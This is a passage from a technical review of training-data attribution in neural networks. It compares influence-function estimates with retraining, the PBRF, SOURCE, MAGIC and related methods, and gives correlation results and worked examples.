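The correlations are a better test of accuracy because they compare the predicted and actual effects of different removals. For the networks trained on 10 percent of MNIST, Bae and colleagues compared predicted changes in test loss with the changes from cold-start retraining, warm-start retraining and the PBRF. The correlations were:

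| Network | Pearson: cold start | Pearson: warm start | Pearson: PBRF | Spearman: cold start | Spearman: warm start | Spearman: PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | −0.55 | 0.22 | 0.98 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.99 |
| LeNet | −0.19 | 0.32 | 0.93 | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.52 |
| AlexNet | −0.16 | 0.51 | 0.99 | −0.08 | 0.58 | 0.99 |
| VGG13 | 0.45 | −0.28 | 0.98 | −0.07 | −0.51 | 0.77 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.81 | −0.06 | 0.09 | 0.76 |

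With only 20 removals, these correlations are very uncertain. By Fisher's method, unrelated predictions would give a correlation between −0.44 and 0.44 about 95 percent of the time. Fifteen of the 20 correlations with retraining fall in that range, and the other five have mixed signs. The MLP's −0.55 probably comes from one or two unusual removals, because its Spearman correlation is 0.01. An appendix gives −0.10 instead of −0.55 for what appears to be the same network. These results provide no evidence that the estimates are systematically backwards, or that they match retraining better for any of the five networks than for the others.

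The difference between the correlations with retraining and with the PBRF is much too large to be chance. Even for ResNet-20, which has the lowest Pearson correlation with the PBRF, the 95 percent interval is 0.57 to 0.92. The intervals for the MLP and AlexNet begin at about 0.95 and 0.97, so the estimates for ResNet-20 probably match the PBRF less well than the estimates for those two networks. LeNet has a high Pearson correlation but a Spearman correlation of only 0.52, which suggests that the estimates predicted its few large effects better than the order of the small ones.

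MLPs trained on three other datasets gave similar results. The influence estimates had Pearson correlations between −0.11 and 0.16 with cold-start retraining and between 0.90 and 0.97 with the PBRF. Using the Hessian instead of the Gauss-Newton matrix, as Basu and colleagues had, lowered some of the correlations with the PBRF, but the Pearson values stayed between 0.85 and 0.98 on all four datasets. The choice of matrix therefore does not explain the failure to match retraining.

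One further experiment brought ordinary retraining closer to the influence estimate without the PBRF. Bae and colleagues trained the network further twice, once with all the data and once without the removed example. They added the difference between the two sets of parameters to θ̃ and measured the test loss there. This removes most of the effect of longer training. The Pearson correlations with the influence estimates, here computed with the Hessian, were:

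| Data for the MLP | Warm start | Two-stage retraining | PBRF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.85 |
| Energy | 0.44 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| MNIST | 0.21 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| FashionMNIST | 0.05 | 0.69 | 0.91 |

This is some of the paper's best evidence that the estimates are informative about real training, because both runs use the ordinary loss. However, Koh and Liang's argument implies that longer training shifts every measured change by the same amount, so correcting for it should not have altered the correlation. Either the extra training moved the parameters too far for that first-order argument to hold, or the correlations combine several test examples that shifted by different amounts.

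### Width, depth and training settings

Bae and colleagues also varied one setting at a time in an MLP trained on 10 percent of MNIST, and measured how each gap changed:

| Setting | Range | Effect of an increase |
|---|---|---|
| Width | 16 to 8,192 units | Lower linearization error |
| Depth | 1 to 15 layers | No strong relationship |
| Training time | 100 to 9,000 epochs | Smaller non-convergence gap |
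| Weight decay | 0.00001 to 0.5 | All five differences shrink |
| Damping | 0.000001 to 0.5 | Lower linearization and solver errors, larger proximity gap |

The result for width fits Zhang and Zhang's experiments, because very wide networks behave almost linearly. The result for weight decay agrees with Basu and colleagues' findings on Iris.

Damping involves a trade-off. By raising it, an analyst could improve an estimate's agreement with the PBRF while making its agreement with retraining worse.

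The lack of a strong relationship with depth conflicts with Basu and colleagues' conclusion, but the experiments measured different things. Bae and colleagues measured distances between outputs in fully connected networks with 1,024 units per layer. Basu and colleagues measured correlations with retraining, in very small networks trained on Iris and in convolutional networks trained on images. If the effects being predicted get smaller with depth, the correlation can fall even though the distance between outputs stays constant. Still, the result is another reason to doubt that depth alone causes the decline.

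### How long predictions last during further training

In 2023, Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, in *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do*, examined five assumptions that influence methods make. They found ways around four of them:

- **Strict convexity.** If the Hessian at a stationary point (one where the gradient is zero) is invertible, a slightly reweighted loss has a stationary point nearby, and the influence formula approximates it. The loss need not be convex.
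- **A well-behaved Hessian.** Most of its eigenvalues cluster near zero, and some are strongly negative. In their ResNet the lowest was about −5, while the weight decay was only 0.0001. They propose computing influence only along the directions with the largest curvature and keeping the others fixed.
- **Irrelevance of the training path.** Retraining may never reach the nearby stationary point. One can account for this by following the effect of an example through every training step.
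- **Additive effects.** TracIn, a method that adds up products of gradients at saved points in training, treats each step's effect as separate. An earlier change in fact alters every later step, and Schioppa and colleagues derived the missing term.

The fifth assumption is that parameters change roughly in proportion to the change in an example's weight. They found no general solution for cases where this assumption fails.

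To see why it fails, write dₜ for the derivative of the parameters after t training steps with respect to extra weight on z. With learning rate η and Hessian Hₜ, their result is equivalent to

dₜ₊₁ = dₜ − ηHₜdₜ − η∇L(z, θₜ)

The last term is the direct effect of z on the current step, and the middle term carries forward its earlier effects. If the curvature is constant and positive in every direction, and η is small enough, d settles at −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ), the derivative used in the influence estimate. This is why more training improves the estimates in a convex model. But where the curvature is negative, the middle term enlarges the earlier effects at every step. With a curvature of −5 and a learning rate of 0.01, an earlier difference grows by a factor of 1.05 per step, or a factor of about 130 over 100 steps if the curvature stays the same.

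Schioppa and colleagues proved that the distance between the original and reweighted training runs is at most

Cε S [1 + exp(2AS)]

where ε is the change in weight, S is the sum of the learning rates so far, and C and A limit how fast the losses and their gradients can change. Such a bound could be far too pessimistic. To check, they gave 16 training examples extra weight and continued training two networks: BERT, a pretrained language model, on labelling sentences as positive or negative, and a ResNet on CIFAR-10. The distance really did grow exponentially, quickly at first and then more slowly.

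They then tested the predictions directly. In each trial they reduced the weight of one of 32 training examples, continued training with the same order of batches, and recorded the loss on 16 test examples at every step. This gave 512 changes in loss at each step to compare with the influence scores. They repeated the experiment 25 times for BERT and nine times for the ResNet.

The correlation for BERT was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and fluctuated around zero. The correlation for the ResNet peaked at only about 0.3 for TracIn and faded more slowly. It also faded for T5 and a vision transformer, and the vision transformer reached a high peak on the same image task as the ResNet. Predictions for BERT stayed accurate for more steps with plain gradient descent than with the Adam optimizer, so no single step limit applies to every network. The runs shared the same batches, so random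 batch order cannot explain the decline.

The choice of solver mattered more in Schioppa and colleagues' experiments than in Bae and colleagues'. Hessian-based estimates computed with conjugate gradients had no predictive power at any step, because that method requires positive curvature. Schioppa and colleagues had to use the conjugate residual method, which does not require it.

Their findings are compatible with the tiny linearization errors that Bae and colleagues measured, because the PBRF prevents the parameters from diverging by penalizing changes in predictions and parameters. Ordinary retraining has no such penalty, so the divergence would appear mainly in the first three gaps. Schioppa and colleagues also criticize the PBRF analysis for relying on convexity. The PBRF only requires a loss that is convex in the network's outputs, so this criticism applies more to the earlier stages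 of the decomposition than to the final comparison.

### Whether the PBRF is the right target

A high correlation between influence estimates and the PBRF is partly by construction, because the estimates are linear approximations to the PBRF. The experiments still had to show that the approximation is accurate when an example is removed entirely and that the solver works. They could not show that the PBRF measures what users want to know.

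One objection is that unlearning an example differs from never having seen it. In the two-parameter model above, the second example has zero loss after training, so its gradient is zero, and the influence estimate and the PBRF both predict that removing it changes nothing. But a model that had never seen it would have ended at a = b = 1 instead of a = 2 and b = 0. Similarly, in a network that fits its training data almost perfectly, an example that shaped the model early in training may have almost no gradient at the end.

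*Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (2024) also argues that estimates from the final model miss how each example affected updates during training. On this view, the word "gap" understates the problem, because all five differences are errors to someone who wants the result of retraining. Sindlinger and colleagues likewise say that the standard repairs to the Hessian make influence functions estimate a quantity further from the leave-one-out effect.

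Bae and colleagues reply that the common uses of influence functions rarely require the exact effects of retraining. To test one such use, they gave random labels to 10 percent of the images in a small MNIST training set, then ranked every image by how much removing it was estimated to change the loss on that same image. The top 20 percent of the PBRF's ranking contained over 80 percent of the mislabelled images, compared with about 20 percent for a random selection of the same size. Influence functions also did much better than random selection.

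This supports the PBRF as a tool for finding suspicious data, but random inspection is a weak baseline. Mislabelled images usually have high losses and large gradients, so ranking images by training loss might also find many of them. The test also doesn't measure whether the PBRF identifies which training images affect the loss on a particular test image.

Schioppa and colleagues provide evidence closer to that use. To correct a wrong prediction, they found the 50 training examples that most supported it, changed their labels to the correct answer for the test example, and trained for at most 50 more steps. For BERT, this corrected far more predictions than relabelling random examples with the same original label. For the ResNet, it raised the success rate by only 2 percent on average. They also tested 14 misclassified comments from a dataset about online toxicity, each of which the method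 had matched to a mislabelled training comment. Correcting the matched comment's label fixed the prediction in an average of 3.0 steps, compared with 5.1 when the matches were shuffled. The sample is small, but in this test influence scores could be used to find examples that would change a particular prediction.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) uses the PBRF to define influence in language models that have not converged. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* (2025) adapts it to changes in a graph's edges, and *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) evaluates estimates for groups of examples against the PBRF rather than against the results of retraining. Using the PBRF as a fixed target makes it easier to compare solvers and approximations, but a method that matches it well may still predict retraining badly.

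Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, propose a target between the two. They distinguish an example's contribution to training from the finished model's sensitivity to it. Someone who has only the finished model, such as a user who downloaded it, cannot rerun the training to measure contribution, but can measure sensitivity by training further. Their target is

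average of [L(t, further training without z) − L(t, further training with all the data)]

The subtraction removes the effect of longer training, as in Bae and colleagues' two-stage method, and averaging over several runs reduces the noise. Unlike the PBRF, this target uses the ordinary training loss and does not penalize changes in the model's predictions.

Wei and colleagues also derived a more general influence formula for a model that has not converged. It replaces ∇L(z, θ̃) with

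∇L(z, θ̃) + ∇²L(z, θ̃) Δ

where Δ is the change that further training on all the data would cause. The extra term accounts for the way the slope of the loss on z changes as training continues. The standard formula leaves it out, which is harmless only if Δ is small.

In tests of eight methods on tabular data, images and text, simple methods that compare gradients without using the Hessian sometimes predicted the effects of further training well at first, but became less accurate as training continued. Influence functions were more stable but never matched the simpler methods' best accuracy. Over the first few steps, the parameters move almost directly along the gradients, so there is little need to correct for curvature. Leaving out the inverse Hessian may therefore give a better estimate of how a finished network would respond to a small amount of further training, with much less computation.

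## Tests with repeated training runs, group removals and language models

Removing one example from a neural network's training data often changes a test loss by less than the random variation between training runs, as in Basu and colleagues' ImageNet test. Researchers have dealt with this noise by averaging over many runs, removing many examples at once, or fixing every random choice in training. First-order predictions can be much more accurate in these tests than in single retraining runs, but most of the tests do not measure the effect of removing one example from ordinary training.

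### Noise between random seeds

A random seed is a number that determines the random choices in a training run. The noise between seeds limits the correlation that even perfect predictions can reach. If the true effects have a standard deviation of s and the noise in one run has a standard deviation of σ, averaging m runs for each removal raises this limit to

s / √(s² + σ²/m)

If the noise is ten times as large as the effects, the correlation depends on the number of runs as follows:

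| Runs averaged per removal | Correlation of perfect predictions |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 25 | 0.45 |
| 100 | 0.71 |
| 400 | 0.89 |

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* describes a similar pattern in a real network with three hidden layers of 128 units, trained on the Concrete dataset to predict the strength of concrete. The researchers removed single examples, retrained with many seeds and recorded the network's output for one fixed test example. Removing different examples shifted the average output only slightly compared with the spread between runs, so the correlation was near zero in single runs and approached 0.9 only over hundreds of seeds. They chose the seeds for the original and retrained networks independently, so the result did not depend on matching the runs.

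According to the poster for *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, influence functions did poorly in earlier leave-one-out tests because those tests used too few training runs. The Concrete experiment supports this only indirectly, because it covers one small network and its predictions came from the step-by-step method, called unrolled differentiation, instead of influence functions.

### What influence functions estimate when training is random

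When training is random, each run draws one model from a probability distribution that depends on the dataset. According to *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, influence functions approximate how removing an example z changes this distribution. Training a model on all the data and then shifting its parameters by the usual predicted change, (1/n)H⁻¹∇L(z, θ̂), gives approximately a draw from the distribution of models trained without z. Repeating this with many seeds gives an estimate of the whole new distribution, including its mean.

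One argument for this account starts from unrolled differentiation, which uses the same step-by-step recursion that Schioppa and colleagues derived. The paper proves that the recursion converges to the influence function's answer at whichever local minimum the run reaches, plus a possible component in directions where the loss is flat. Different seeds can lead to different minima. The proof requires training to converge quickly enough to a minimum with a suitably decreasing learning rate, and the removed example's gradient to have no component in the flat directions. If training ends at a saddle point, where the loss curves downward in some direction, the recursion can diverge.

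A second argument treats the trained parameters as a draw from a Boltzmann distribution, in which the probability of θ is proportional to exp(−βR(θ)). As β grows, the distribution concentrates on the parameters with the lowest loss. The paper proves that, in that limit, the influence function gives the best small shift from the original distribution to the new one. Both arguments concern very small changes in an example's weight, so they do not guarantee accuracy when the example is removed entirely.

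In an experiment on the Concrete dataset, the predictions of influence functions and unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 0.9 late in training. Even if unrolled differentiation also has a correlation of 0.9 with the true average effects, the correlation between influence functions and those effects could be as low as 0.9² − (1 − 0.9²) = 0.62. The two results therefore make it plausible that influence functions predict average leave-one-out effects on this dataset, but do not establish a correlation of 0.9.

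The researchers also ranked 20 random groups of training examples by how much removing each group changed the mean of the network's output, its variance, or its whole distribution. They measured change in the whole distribution by Wasserstein distance, which reflects how far the values of one distribution would have to move to match another. The top two groups for the mean overlapped by about half with the top two for the whole distribution. Their overlap with the top two for variance was 8 percent for Concrete and 11 percent for MNIST, about the 10 percent expected by chance. Only unrolled differentiation predicted changes in variance well.

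Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025), in *F-INE*, define a training example's influence as how easily one can tell from a model's behaviour whether the example was in its training data. They illustrate the need for this definition with two suspect examples. Removing the first always raises accuracy by 0.1 percent, while removing the second raises it by 1 percent in a tenth of runs and has no effect in the rest. The average gain is the same, but someone who trains once should prefer to remove the first, and someone who trains many models and keeps the best should prefer to remove the second.

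Panda and colleagues argue that the many small steps of training make such comparisons approximately Gaussian, so a single number, μ, can summarize them. This number is the distance, in standard deviations, between the means of two normal distributions, one with the example and one without. If removing an example shifts a loss by 0.001 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, μ is 0.1. A test with a 5 percent false alarm rate would then detect the removal only about 6 percent of the time.

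Their algorithm, f-INE, estimates μ from gradients collected during a single training run. They used it to find poisoned fine-tuning examples that steered the opinions in the output of the language model Llama-3.1-8B. Because μ measures an effect relative to noise, it does not predict how much the loss will change.

### Group removals and the linear datamodeling score

How much it helps to remove a group instead of one example depends on the group's size. If effects add up and single effects have a standard deviation of s, the effects of random groups of k examples have a standard deviation of

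s √[k(1 − k/n)]

With 50,000 training examples, this is 22s for groups of 500 and 112s for groups of 25,000. If the noise is 10s and each group gets one training run, the expected correlation for perfect predictions is 0.10 for single removals, 0.91 for groups of 500 and above 0.99 for groups of 25,000.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the usual measure of accuracy for group removals. It is calculated as follows:

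1. Remove a random group of a fixed size, such as half the training data, and retrain the model. Some researchers average several runs for each group.
2. Add up the influence scores of the removed examples to predict the change in the test result.
3. Repeat this for many groups and compute the Spearman correlation between the predicted and actual changes.
4. Average the correlations over many test examples.

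The scores that Wang and colleagues reported for ASTRA and EK-FAC are of this kind.

Suppose a training set has four examples, A, B, C and D, with scores of 4, 2, 1 and 0. Removing each possible pair gives these results:

| Pair removed | Sum of scores | Actual change in test loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6 | 0.90 |
| A and C | 5 | 0.70 |
| A and D | 4 | 0.60 |
| B and C | 3 | 0.35 |
| B and D | 2 | 0.30 |
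| C and D | 1 | 0.10 |

The order is the same in both columns, so the LDS is 1. But suppose the network can make up for any one missing example by using the other three, so that removing A, B, C or D alone changes the loss by less than 0.01. The scores of A, B and C would then greatly overstate their leave-one-out effects, and those tiny effects could be in any order, which a test that removes pairs cannot detect.

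Near-duplicates in real datasets create the same problem. Like any Spearman correlation, the LDS also ignores scale.

A high LDS provides some evidence about single examples. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a group's effect is exactly the sum of its examples' effects, the Pearson correlation between predicted and true effects is the same across random groups as across single examples. Even then, a high score may depend mostly on a few large effects.

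### SOURCE

Unrolled differentiation accounts for how long training lasted and when the model saw each example, but the usual version stores every intermediate set of parameters. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024) write in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* that no one had applied the exact method to a network with more than 300,000 parameters. They developed an approximation, SOURCE, that needs only a few saved checkpoints.

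SOURCE divides training into segments, usually three, and treats the gradients and the Hessian as constant on average within each one. For a segment of K steps with learning rate η, average Hessian H and average gradient g, the predicted change in the parameters from removing z is

(1/n) [I − exp(−ηKH)] H⁻¹g

Later segments then shrink this change, almost to nothing where the curvature is high and very little where the loss is flat. In a direction with curvature c, the formula multiplies the gradient by [1 − exp(−ηKc)]/c, whereas the undamped influence estimate multiplies it by 1/c. With a learning rate of 0.1 and 100 steps, the multipliers are:

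| Curvature | Undamped influence estimate | SOURCE, one segment | Influence estimate with damping of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 6.3 | 5.0 |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9.95 | 9.9 |

In a nearly flat direction, 100 steps are too few for the parameters to move as far as the undamped estimate predicts. Damping of 1/(ηK) has nearly the same effect as limiting the number of steps. Raising the damping widened the proximity gap in the PBRF analysis, but the right amount of damping can bring the estimate closer to the result of stopping ordinary training early.

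The researchers compared SOURCE with other methods, including influence functions computed with EK-FAC, on tasks ranging from regression to language modelling with GPT-2, which has about 120 million parameters. They removed 100 random groups for each task and retrained up to 100 times per group. With a single trained model, SOURCE consistently had the highest LDS. Averaging over ten models greatly improved both SOURCE and influence functions, although SOURCE was no longer the best for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. In networks trained for only three passes through modified data, influence functions did worse than TracIn, while SOURCE still did best. With six checkpoints, SOURCE takes about six times as much computation as influence functions.

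When the researchers removed only one example, however, the correlations fell sharply for every method, including SOURCE. Since this happened to all the methods, noise in the retraining is a likely cause, and even 100 runs may be too few to overcome it. But the test cannot rule out that all the methods rank single examples badly.

*Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation* (Tan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports better results for single examples. Its method, Diff-In, estimates how an example's influence changes between consecutive training steps and adds up the changes. The researchers compared it with retraining for the 30 most influential examples in each of three settings: ResNet-18 and the deeper ResNet-101 on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. Diff-In's predictions were closer to the retraining results than those of other methods, while standard influence estimates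 correlated only weakly with the retraining results. This evidence covers only a few selected examples, and on ImageNet a close match also depends on how well the experiment controlled randomness.

### MAGIC and fixed randomness

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid seed noise by fixing the initial parameters, the order of the data and every other random choice. Retraining then differs from the original run only because of the removed data. They justify this by splitting the average error of a prediction into two parts:

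average of (prediction − result)² = (prediction − average result)² + variance of the results

No method that predicts from the dataset alone can reduce the variance. Fixing the random choices reduces it to zero, which makes a perfect prediction possible.

MAGIC computes the exact derivative of the test loss with respect to the weight of each training example. It starts with the gradient of the test loss at the final parameters and works backwards through training. At each step, it calculates how the parameters at that point affect the final test loss and how much each example in the batch contributed through its gradient. The sum of an example's contributions over all steps is its derivative. The algorithm stores about log T of the T intermediate states and recomputes the others, which adds about T log T training steps in theory.

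MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 when a random 1 percent of the training images were removed, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. Ilyas and Engstrom also fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model, on about 270,000 instruction-and-answer examples and predicted its loss on 32 multiple-choice questions. When they removed a random 1 percent of these examples, MAGIC scored 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than chance. MAGIC also predicted the sizes of the changes well. Its accuracy fell as the share removed rose towards 20 percent, as expected of a first-order approximation. Bergson's *SOURCE (Approximate Unrolling)*, a documentation page for a data attribution library, places SOURCE between influence functions and MAGIC in accuracy.

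Like the standard influence estimate, MAGIC treats the effect of removing data as linear in the examples' weights. Its accuracy shows that this approximation can work in a deep network, even when hundreds of images are removed. Much of the standard estimate's error in deep networks must therefore come from using a formula based on the final model instead of differentiating through training, or from approximating that model's curvature.

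This conclusion applies to training procedures that respond smoothly to small changes in the data. In other procedures, doubling a small change in an example's weight might not come close to doubling its effect. Ilyas and Engstrom note that many standard procedures are not smooth enough and may need changes. One workaround is to begin the analysis after a few hundred training steps, but this misses the effects of data used before then. For Gemma-2B, they analysed only the fine-tuning, which adjusted a small set of added parameters and left the original ones fixed.

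MAGIC's predictions apply to one particular training run. With another seed, removing the same example could have a different effect, as K and Søgaard found for small networks. Ilyas and Engstrom point out that averaging MAGIC's predictions over seeds would estimate the average effect of removing data. They report results for groups of hundreds or thousands of examples, so the correlations of 0.96 and 0.97 are not leave-one-out correlations.

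### Reducing MAGIC's computation

MAGIC needs a separate backward pass through training for each test example, which takes three to five times as much computation as training the model once. On CIFAR-10, each pass takes about 15 minutes on one A100 graphics card, so 500 test images would take about 125 hours. The earlier methods took 20 to 100 times as long as MAGIC for a single test image, but their computation barely increases with more test images.

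In September 2026, Chen and colleagues introduced two methods, MAGE and SPELL, that share backward passes between test examples. Because differentiation is linear, one pass can compute the influence of every training example on a weighted sum of many test losses. After several passes with different weights on the test losses, the methods combine the results to approximate the influence on each loss. To determine how to combine them, the methods run a forward pass for each backward pass and track how the parameters respond to changes in the weights on the training examples.

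MAGE chooses the weighted sums to make the estimated influences as close as possible to MAGIC's. SPELL chooses them to improve the LDS. Chen and colleagues tested both on 500 test examples, using ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10 and a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on TinyStories, a collection of simple stories. The scores for removing a random 1 percent of the training data were:

| Method | Backward passes | LDS, CIFAR-10 | LDS, TinyStories |
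|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | 500 | 0.91 | 0.995 |
| SPELL | 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| SPELL | 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| MAGE | 100 | 0.34 | 0.43 |
| MAGE | 50 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

Even with SPELL, using a fifth of the backward passes cut the score roughly in half. SPELL was still more accurate than the alternatives tested, but far less accurate than MAGIC.

MAGE's apparent accuracy on CIFAR-10 also depends heavily on the measure used. With 100 passes, the overall error in its influence values was only 16 percent of their total size, measured by the root of the sum of squares, yet its LDS was 0.34. The overall error gives most weight to test images with large influence values, whereas the LDS counts every test image equally, so MAGE can reproduce the large values well and still predict poorly for most images.

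### Language models retrained without chosen grammar or facts

In November 2026, Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether influence scores find training text that is relevant to what a language model has learned. They trained GPT-2-style models on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens (words or parts of words). For each test they chose a property, such as a grammatical pattern or a fact, and trained one model on all the text and another without the examples containing it. If only the first model preferred correct sentences to incorrect ones, this confirmed that the preference depended on the removed text. They then checked whether influence scores ranked that text highly.

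The grammar tests covered four patterns. One was the agreement of reflexive pronouns, as in "The boy hurt himself" instead of "The boy hurt herself". The others were sentences beginning with "there are", questions with words such as "which", and words such as "anymore" that usually need a negative. Sindlinger and colleagues used a parser to find the relevant sentences in the training text. For each pattern, they computed influence scores for a sample of 5 million sentences with the same proportion of relevant sentences as the training text.

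For the factual tests, the researchers used BEAR, a set of 7,731 relations between pairs of entities, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland. Only 601 of these pairs appeared together more than ten times in the 5.6-billion-token training text. The model trained on this text answered 3.6 percent of the questions correctly, which is close to guessing because the questions have an average of about 32 possible answers. The original small and medium GPT-2 models answered 7.1 and 10.1 percent correctly. The researchers therefore trained another model on English Wikipedia for these tests.

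They compared three ways of handling the Hessian: K-FAC; TrackStar, a simpler approximation; and GradSim, which omits the Hessian and compares gradients directly. They also subtracted each training sentence's influence on an incorrect test sentence from its influence on the correct one. The two test sentences differ only in the chosen property, so this should remove influence that comes from their shared words or topic.

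On average, the highest-ranked training examples were relevant, but they did not always contain the chosen grammar or fact. How many were relevant, and in what way, varied with the property, the size of the model and the method. Earlier work on facts had also found mixed results. Sindlinger and colleagues cite a study of models with 7 and 35 billion parameters in which a text supporting the fact was among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 percent of cases. In another study, a keyword search was more reliable than TrackStar at finding texts that stated the fact.

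These experiments test whether the scores identify relevant sentences, not whether they predict changes in loss. Suppose a model learns to use "himself" from 10,000 sentences. Removing all of them could destroy the ability, while removing any one might have no measurable effect. A ranking with those sentences at the top would correctly identify the source of the ability, but it would not show that the scores predict leave-one-out effects. A sentence without "himself" could also help the model learn how pronouns agree with nouns, so a high score for it is not necessarily an error.
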